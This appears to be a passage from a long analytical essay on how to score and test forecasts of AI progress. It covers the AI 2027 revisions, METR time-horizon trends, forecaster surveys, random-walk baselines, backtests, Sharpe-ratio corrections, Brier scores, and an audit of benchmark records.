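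New evidence should change a forecast, and forecasters have published reasons for revising theirs in both directions. A sound forecaster should also be unable to predict the direction of the next revision, because the current forecast should already account for anything foreseeable. The revisions should not be too large in total either. If a forecaster first gives an event a 50 per cent chance, the squared changes in that probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. A swing from 50 per cent to 20 and back adds 0.18 to that sum and leaves the forecaster as uncertain as before, so someone who makes such swings often is overreacting to news.

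That test needs probabilities for one fixed event, and the team has changed its milestones. In August it also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so if a company or a government slows development, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was right. The ranges are also wide. Lifland's 80 per cent interval for the automated coder in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and hardly any outcome could contradict it.

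Still, parts of the forecast failed, and the authors said so. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a 1.7 speedup by November below 4 per cent. In August, Lifland wrote that his own 2030 date for a superhuman coder looked better than the December 2028 date from an earlier model. By November, he expected a more advanced milestone before either date.

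Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks much of it was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. If he is right, the August forecasts were badly out of date when the team published them. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

The November dates depend heavily on evidence from one company. The team's simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them extend Anthropic's figures, such as its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra found METR's report alarming, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as agreeing that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality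 of concrete evidence".

### Contests, tournaments and surveys

Other forecasters have relied less on a single trend line. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. Their median prediction on MATH was 12.7 per cent, and the best model scored 50.3. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was 67.5. They slightly overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

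In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now runs a regular panel of AI experts, but most of the panel's questions concern 2027, 2030 and later.

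AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI reports the following results.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
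| Yearly revenue of three developers | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting scores for the first, second and fifth benchmarks include o3's results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 raised the best score from 2 per cent to 24 per cent, so people who answered before the announcement had a much harder question.

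The forecasters were right or somewhat low on every benchmark except SWE-bench. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half. Some of that error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. But even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, those who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

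The forecasters were an unusual group. Half expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to something extremely bad. The half with shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest. A year of benchmark scores is apparently little help in judging who is right about 2030, since people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what they mean.

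Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion. The deadline for her 2026 predictions is 31 December. They include $110 billion of combined revenue, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and five tasks that AI would probably still fail. One of these tasks was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal of mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI's mathematical results this year have already exceeded that prediction.

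### Forecasts that progress would stall

Sceptics seldom give dates, but those who do should be scored the same way. The best-known plateau forecast is a sigmoid fitted to METR's data, which levels off at about 200 minutes. By November, the week-long tasks reported on METR's new suite were 12 times as long as that ceiling. METR's seven-month doubling trend, extended from the last model in the same data, was also too low, by a factor of about four. The sigmoid's error is growing much faster than the trend's.

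*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or substantially speed up software projects, by the end of 2027. The author also expects to still believe that AI improves his or her own productivity by less than 25 per cent and that people who report more are mistaken, a forecast nobody else can check. The evidence on productivity was respectable at the time. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The deadline is still a year away, but the forecast about software projects now looks likely to fail.

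In *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. An AI 2027 author replied in the comments that the whole team also expected timelines to be longer than 2027. The team has since abandoned that view.

Some narrower doubts have proved correct. Sceptics of pretraining were right that it had stalled by 2025, when GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but wrong if they inferred that models would stop improving.

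Anthropic has forecast that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6 per cent and criticised Anthropic for making no intermediate predictions that anyone could check progress against. Early 2027 is now weeks or months away. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

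### Famous forecasts and lucky ones

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for judging forecasting, because few readers remember the forecasters who were wrong. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo became known partly for his essay from that year, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Among its misses, the essay expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

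The yearly State of AI Report keeps every prediction it makes, so it gives a fairer picture than selected examples do. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the 48 per cent hit rate means little without a measure of how hard the predictions were, and the report's writers both choose and grade them.

A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. AGI Friday asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump he predicted for 2027 came almost entirely from unhobbling rather than from larger base models. He would be right about the date, but the result wouldn't justify extending his graph to 2030, because the graph plots effective compute. Similarly, one version of AI 2027's timelines model gave August 2027 as its median for a superhuman coder, before critics found mistakes in the model. If the coder arrives then, the forecast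 will have been right despite those mistakes.

### Trend lines against judgement

Expert forecasts have been least accurate when forecasters ignored the trend. After reading explanations from some of AI Digest's respondents, Epoch AI thinks they underestimated Cybench scores partly because they reasoned from how hard the problems looked instead of extending the existing scores. Steinhardt's forecasters and the superforecasters of 2022 also expected much less progress than occurred.

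When people do use the trend, their judgement adds little, at least in one small sample. Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves predicted 87 per cent on SWE-bench and 66 per cent on Cybench for January 2026, assuming the best scaffolds. The survey's median forecasts for December 2025, from several hundred interested people, were 88 and 62 per cent. Both methods were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench, and the simple formula did about as well as the survey median.

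Neither method predicted the acceleration in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either.

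## How to test an extrapolation

To test a trend fairly, a forecaster has to settle most of the details before the result exists. Suppose that in December 2026 she wants to test the growth of METR's time horizons over the coming year. Her question has to specify whose AI, which tasks and how often the AI must succeed. Without those details, nobody could score an answer to "How long a task will AI be able to do by the end of 2027?"

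A usable version is "What is the highest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 December 2027, on the TH2 suite as it stood in December 2026, for a model that the public could use?" This specifies the quantity and the populations of models and tasks, and it excludes models not released to the public. It also needs a rule for what happens if METR publishes nothing, such as voiding the forecast.

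Small changes in wording can greatly change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Technical terms can also be ambiguous. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which changes a FLOP figure by a factor of two. His forecasting group even had to define "leading lab", and settled on a lab that, within the past two years, had done a training run at least one-hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time.

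### Freezing the method

Costa treats a benchmark score as depending on the model, the benchmark, its version, the scaffold, the inference budget, the marking procedure and the date. A test of progress should let only the model and the date vary, so the forecaster specifies METR's standard scaffold, a maximum spend per attempt and the version of the program that converts passes and failures into a time horizon. The version matters because in March 2026 METR lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent just by correcting its curve fitting.

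She then puts the data, the code and the forecast in one folder and publishes its hash, a short string that a standard program computes from the contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so anyone can later check that she altered nothing.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) is a thorough example from finance. It tested neural networks trained on many kinds of time series. The researchers registered a plan, recorded hashes and wrote all the code for the final forecasts before they opened the blind data. A separate AI agent then audited the work. It received only the code, the plan and the hashes, and it read the results log after finishing its own checks. It rescored every saved forecast with its own program and reran about 250 forecasts for each model except one, which it skipped to save computing power. The paper acknowledges that this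 audit was neither human peer review nor a full reproduction.

A forecaster who freezes a forecast can still change her mind by publishing a new one beside it, and others can score both. Saks complains that Ajeya Cotra moved her median date from about 2052 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022 without having set a rule in advance for how new evidence would change the weights in her model. The revision may have been wise, but without such a rule nobody could count it as a success of the original method.

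### A baseline to beat

A forecast of "about 200 hours" is hard to score because readers can't tell from it how surprising 100 or 400 would be. The forecaster should give a probability for every range of outcomes. She also needs a simple baseline to tell whether her method improves on a naive forecast.

A good baseline for a growing quantity is a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon to base 2, so that adding 1 to y doubles the horizon. In each period,

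y(next) = y(now) + μ + noise

where μ is the average growth per period, called the drift, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The forecast for τ periods ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. Estimating the drift takes only the first and last points of the record, because the changes in between add up to the difference between them.

A fitted trend line behaves differently. It treats each departure as temporary, so after an unusually strong model it predicts a return to the line. The random walk treats the departure as permanent and starts from the latest point. Its errors therefore accumulate, and if the drift comes from m past periods, the variance of the forecast error is

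σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is future noise. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with the square of τ because a wrong rate adds to the forecast error at every step. When the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, τ equals m and the two terms are equal.

Suppose the record horizon is 40 hours and has grown by 0.6 doublings a quarter over the past eight quarters, or one doubling every five months, and that σ is 0.4 doublings. A year ahead (τ = 4), the central forecast is 211 hours. The variance is 0.16 × (4 + 2) = 0.96, so the standard deviation is 0.98 doublings. Because σ is also estimated from only eight changes, a 95 per cent interval must extend 2.36 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a range of 42 to about 1,050 hours.

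Four years ahead, the standard deviation is 2.8 doublings and the interval extends 6.6 doublings each way, as much as the horizon would grow in 33 months at the central rate. Two thirds of that variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. A forecaster who claims a much narrower interval for 2030 needs information beyond the past eight quarters.

### Walking forward through the past

The forecaster can use a walk-forward backtest to get a first indication of whether her method works, without waiting a year. In the backtest, she repeats the forecast at a series of past dates.

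1. Choose a past date and discard everything published after it, including later corrections to earlier figures.
2. Fit the method to what remains, using the same rule each time for how far back to look.
3. Record its forecasts for the following periods.
4. Compare them with what happened.
5. Move the date forward by one period and repeat until the data run out.
6. Do the same with the baseline and compare the average errors.

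Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They started with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. At each date they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data. They made 406 forecasts for solar panels, which had 34 years of data, and 8,212 across all the technologies.

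The errors grew with τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to persistent noise, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. But they chose the size of the correction to fit those same errors, so the match is partly in-sample. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

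Their forecast for solar panels shows how cautious the method is. The price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year for over three decades, yet they gave a 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. By comparison, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

Farmer and Lafond also found that a longer record gave smaller forecast errors, up to the 16 years they could test well, which counts against starting a trend line at the latest apparent bend. But their evidence only partly applies to AI. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done, and so they excluded nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier records. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by an average of 57 per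 cent a year. An AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so their data don't show how much noise to expect at that rate.

The same method works on a small scale with METR's original suite. Each forecast of a later model starts from the model in the table's first column and uses the drift estimated between that model and the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. The last two columns give the error in doublings for the random walk and for a forecast of no change.

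| Forecast made at the release of | Model forecast | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 66 | 94 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 96 | 138 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 | 289 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 143 | 138 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 216 | 289 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
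| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 206 | 289 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The random walk's typical error is a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.7 for no change, so the trend contained useful information. The random walk's forecasts were still too low in five of the six cases. The cases are not independent, because they share three outcomes, and one unusually strong model accounts for three of the six. The table also breaks the first rule by using METR's later, revised figure of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A strict backtest would use the 59 minutes that METR originally published in March 2025.

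Backtests have a further problem when a language model makes the forecasts. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may describe what happened in 2025, so the model may be recalling that year's events instead of forecasting them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* studies this temporal leakage, which is hard to prevent by telling the model to ignore what it knows. The safest check is to use questions whose answers did not exist when the model's training ended.

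### Correcting for the curves tried

The forecaster has probably tried other curves before registering one. Her record should list every curve she tried, because the best of many useless methods can look very good by luck.

Quantitative finance has worked out how good. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of the returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, considered N independent strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. After a year of historical data, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is about

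(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is 0.577, e is 2.718 and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula gives 1.57 for ten strategies and 2.77 for two hundred. A longer record helps, because the expected best falls with the square root of the number of years. But even with five years of data, 45 worthless strategies are enough to produce one with an apparent Sharpe ratio of 1.

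Setting some data aside doesn't solve this by itself. A researcher who checks two hundred strategies against the held-out data will find some that pass by luck, and outsiders can't tell how many she checked. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to report six months later how it had done on data that did not yet exist.

If the search has already happened, the researcher can raise the standard that the best result must meet. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adjusts the ratio for the number of trials and for non-normal returns. Harvey (2013) proposes a "haircut" that reduces the reported ratio according to how many tests came before it. For forecast comparisons, researchers can use Hansen's test to check whether the best of several models beats a baseline by more than luck would explain, given how many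 were compared. In the study of index futures, the test gave a p-value of 1, so there was no evidence that any of the neural networks beat the baseline.

These corrections fit AI forecasts less well. Someone fitting METR's data could produce about 192 forecasts by making different choices. If those forecasts were independent and worthless, the best would look about 2.75 standard errors better than the average. But they overlap heavily, and if they amount to only ten independent trials, the gap falls to 1.57. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which requires a record of every trial. Saks, who wants to apply the financial correction to AI, admits that forecasters rarely disclose how many variants they tried and often couldn't list them. The correction also assumes that returns behave the same way throughout the record,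 which isn't true of AI progress.

Simulations make the count even harder. According to Saks, Tom Davidson's 2023 model has about 70 parameters, and its published sensitivity analysis changed them one at a time. Readers therefore cannot know how the result behaves when two inputs are wrong together. Seventy parameters form 2,415 pairs, but it would be wrong to correct for that number because Davidson did not choose the best of 2,415 forecasts.

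A forecaster who registers a single curve in advance and scores it on new data doesn't have to correct for the variants she discarded earlier. If she registers five curves and later reports the best, she has to correct for having chosen among five.

### Scoring two forecasters

For a single forecast, the Brier score is (P − Y)², where P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70 per cent, 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent and 0.30 from forecasting 100 per cent.

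Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects them to double every seven. Both start from 40 hours and allow a standard deviation of one doubling at the end of the year. These are the probabilities that the record horizon will reach each of three lengths, according to the two forecasters and the random walk described above.

| Horizon by 31 December 2027 | 4-month forecaster | 7-month forecaster | Random walk |
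|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 hours | 98% | 76% | 90% |
| At least 160 hours | 84% | 39% | 65% |
| At least 320 hours | 50% | 10% | 28% |

If the result is 200 hours, the first two events have happened and the third has not. The 4-month forecaster's scores are 0.02², 0.16² and 0.50², which average 0.092. The 7-month forecaster's are 0.24², 0.61² and 0.10², which average 0.147. The averages for this and two other possible results are as follows.

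| Result | 4-month forecaster | 7-month forecaster | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.319 | 0.073 | 0.170 |
| 200 hours | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.070 |
| 350 hours | 0.092 | 0.413 | 0.217 |

At 200 hours the 4-month forecaster beats her rival but loses to the random walk, so her win isn't evidence that she knows more than the recent average. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures how much a forecast P improves on a crowd's forecast c₀ as (c₀ − Y)² − (P − Y)², where Y is the outcome. With the random walk in place of the crowd, the improvement on the 160-hour question is 0.10 for the 4-month forecaster and −0.25 for her rival.

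The three questions still share a single outcome, so they can't establish which forecaster is better in general. Rare events make short records especially misleading. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance each year. Someone who always says 0 per cent will score better than someone who says 2 per cent until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average. If it comes in the fiftieth year, their total scores are 1.00 and 0.98, where lower is better, so the forecaster who said 2 per cent moves ahead. A forecaster who allows a small chance each year that the AI trend will break has the same disadvantage for as long as the trend holds.

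### How long rival curves take to separate

A scoring date is too early if the gap between the rival curves is still too small to measure. METR's horizon estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, which is one doubling. Measuring growth requires two estimates, one at the start and one at the end. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the growth is √2 (about 1.4) doublings.

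If the horizon doubles every four months, it gains t/4 doublings in t months. On a plateau it gains none, so the gap between the two forecasts reaches 1.41 doublings after 5.7 months. If the alternative is a doubling time of seven months, the gap is t/4 − t/7, which takes 13.2 months to reach 1.41. Distinguishing a doubling time of four months from one of 3.6 months, the figure found for 2024 onward on METR's original suite, would take more than four years.

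The one-year test is therefore slightly too short to separate the two forecasters, because their central forecasts differ by 1.29 doublings in December 2027. At 13 months the true gap would only just equal the margin of error, and the measured gap would fall short of that margin about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of telling the curves apart, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the margin of error, which takes 8 months when the alternative is a plateau and 19 months when it is the seven-month doubling. The forecaster could keep December 2027 as a first scoring date and add a second in July 2028.

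These times would double if each measured horizon were uncertain by a factor of four. METR says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single horizons, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all models. The true times may therefore be a little shorter. But they could also be longer, because the calculation assumes that each curve is exact, and real progress would fluctuate around either one.

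METR's January 2026 note, for example, reports that time horizons had grown about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, in the nine months since the original paper. That is far more than the margin of 1.41 doublings, so it rules out a plateau over that period. A seven-month doubling time would have given 1.3 doublings. Observed growth exceeded that by another 1.3, which is just inside the margin, so a cautious reader in January could suspect that the seven-month trend was too slow but could not yet reject it on those two measurements.

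Forecasts of steady and accelerating growth diverge later. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027 and the straight line ten months later. At the straight line's doubling time of 4.3 months, that is a gap of 2.3 doublings, which measurements accurate to a factor of two could detect. But METR would have to measure horizons between 150 and 730 hours that accurately. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on suite 1.1, and Nguyen and Fithian think it will be difficult to extend the measure past tasks of about 30 hours. TH2 has longer tasks, but it can settle the question only if they are long enough and it measures these horizons accurately.

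### Costa's audit of the public record

A test of this kind also needs compatible records. Costa's audit used the public evidence available on 12 August 2026 and covered 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download. It recorded 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections.

Training compute estimates existed for 43 of the systems, including all the open ones. METR horizons existed for 26, all closed. The seven systems with both are not a random sample, because developers decide which systems' compute becomes public.

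The evidence also came from few sources. Of 71 quantitative events, not counting releases, 52 (73 per cent) came from METR's time-horizon programme, and six had appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Costa calculates that the 71 events were as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally represented sources. Errors in METR's tasks, or in its figures for how long humans take to complete them, would affect all 52 results together, so they are not independent confirmations. The 73 per cent somewhat overstates the dependence, though, because the 52 results include both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of METR's 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58 per cent.

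Costa then tested whether a trend can continue across a change of benchmark. For seven systems with horizon estimates on both of METR's suites, he plotted the logarithm of the newer estimate against that of the older one. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The slope was 1.206, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on suite 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on suite 1.1, so a doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models were the same. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28.

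The choice of scale can change the result of a test. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope between the two sets of scores was 1.31 for raw percentages, 1.98 for their logarithms, and 0.98 for the logarithms of the odds. A slope this close to 1 suggests that the benchmarks differ by a roughly constant amount on the log-odds scale. A forecaster who joins the two benchmarks into one trend should choose a scale before seeing which one makes the line straight.

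With only six or seven shared systems, Costa's method can reliably detect only large changes. It has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of scale of about 25 per cent. To detect a 10 per cent change, it would need about 31 shared systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. An undetected 10 per cent change would turn a doubling time of four months into one of 3.6 months, and it would take years to confirm that difference from the trend itself.

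All of these results come from a sample that Costa selected himself, partly to relate compute to ability. He lists four systems that he knows are missing, so his percentages describe his collection rather than the whole field. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, and errors in them would usually make the slope look too shallow. His strongest finding, that compute and horizon figures are rarely available for the same system, depends less on such choices, because METR had published no horizon for any of the 35 open models he included.

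He concludes that anyone publishing a dated forecast should also publish the precise target, the benchmark version and how it links to earlier ones, the full test set-up, the data connecting the predictor to the outcome, how much the sources depend on one another, and a frozen backtest. For the test of METR's trend, the benchmark version and its link to earlier ones are the most urgent. METR could run older models of varying ability on both suite 1.1 and TH2. Without that, a reader in December 2027 won't know how much of any change in the doubling time came from the tasks.

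### Thin data and urgent decisions

Forecasters don't have the data for all of these tests. Sarma and colleagues agree that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check whether its probabilities are reliable. Having less data is a reason to widen a forecast, and the random walk can be used to calculate by how much. In the example, using four past quarters instead of eight widens the one-year interval from a factor of five in each direction to a factor of 12. Farmer and Lafond often had only 15 or 20 yearly figures for a technology, so they pooled many technologies to test one method. AI forecasters could pool benchmarks in the same way.

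Filling some of the gaps would also cost little compared with training a leading model. Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open models. Their training compute is public, so each new time horizon would add a system with both compute and time horizon measured.

The objection about urgency is stronger, because some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years and a 19-month test could use up much of that time. But a government can act on a forecast the day it is registered and learn from the score later. Costa says his standard does not require waiting for perfect measurement. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios of defence planners, who prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability.

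They recommend deciding in advance which observations would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Models were reportedly finishing week-long tasks in November 2026, so a two-week project is only one doubling away. A trigger that close needs to be defined as precisely as a forecast, specifying the success rate, the kind of project and who judges the work. Otherwise officials will argue about whether it has happened instead of acting on it.

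Sometimes a decision has to rest on a forecast that would fail most of these tests, and whether that matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if models gain a certain ability by 2028. It is worth buying if the chance of that exceeds 5 per cent. If one curve gives 10 per cent and another gives 40, the safeguard is worth buying on either curve, even though the forecast is a poor guide to the date. If the safeguard costs $5 million, the chance has to exceed 25 per cent, so whether it is worth buying depends on which curve is right. That gives the buyer a reason to pay for better evidence, or to start with a smaller step that can be reversed.

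Sempere complained in 2023 that AI forecasting questions were seldom tied to decisions like this one. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask what would happen under different policies. Such questions are more useful but harder to score. If a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of serious harm unless developers add a safeguard, and they add it, nobody will learn whether 40 per cent was right. The forecaster can still record a prediction of the safeguard's effects in advance, such as how often a model will succeed at a dangerous task with and without it, and those effects can be measured within months.
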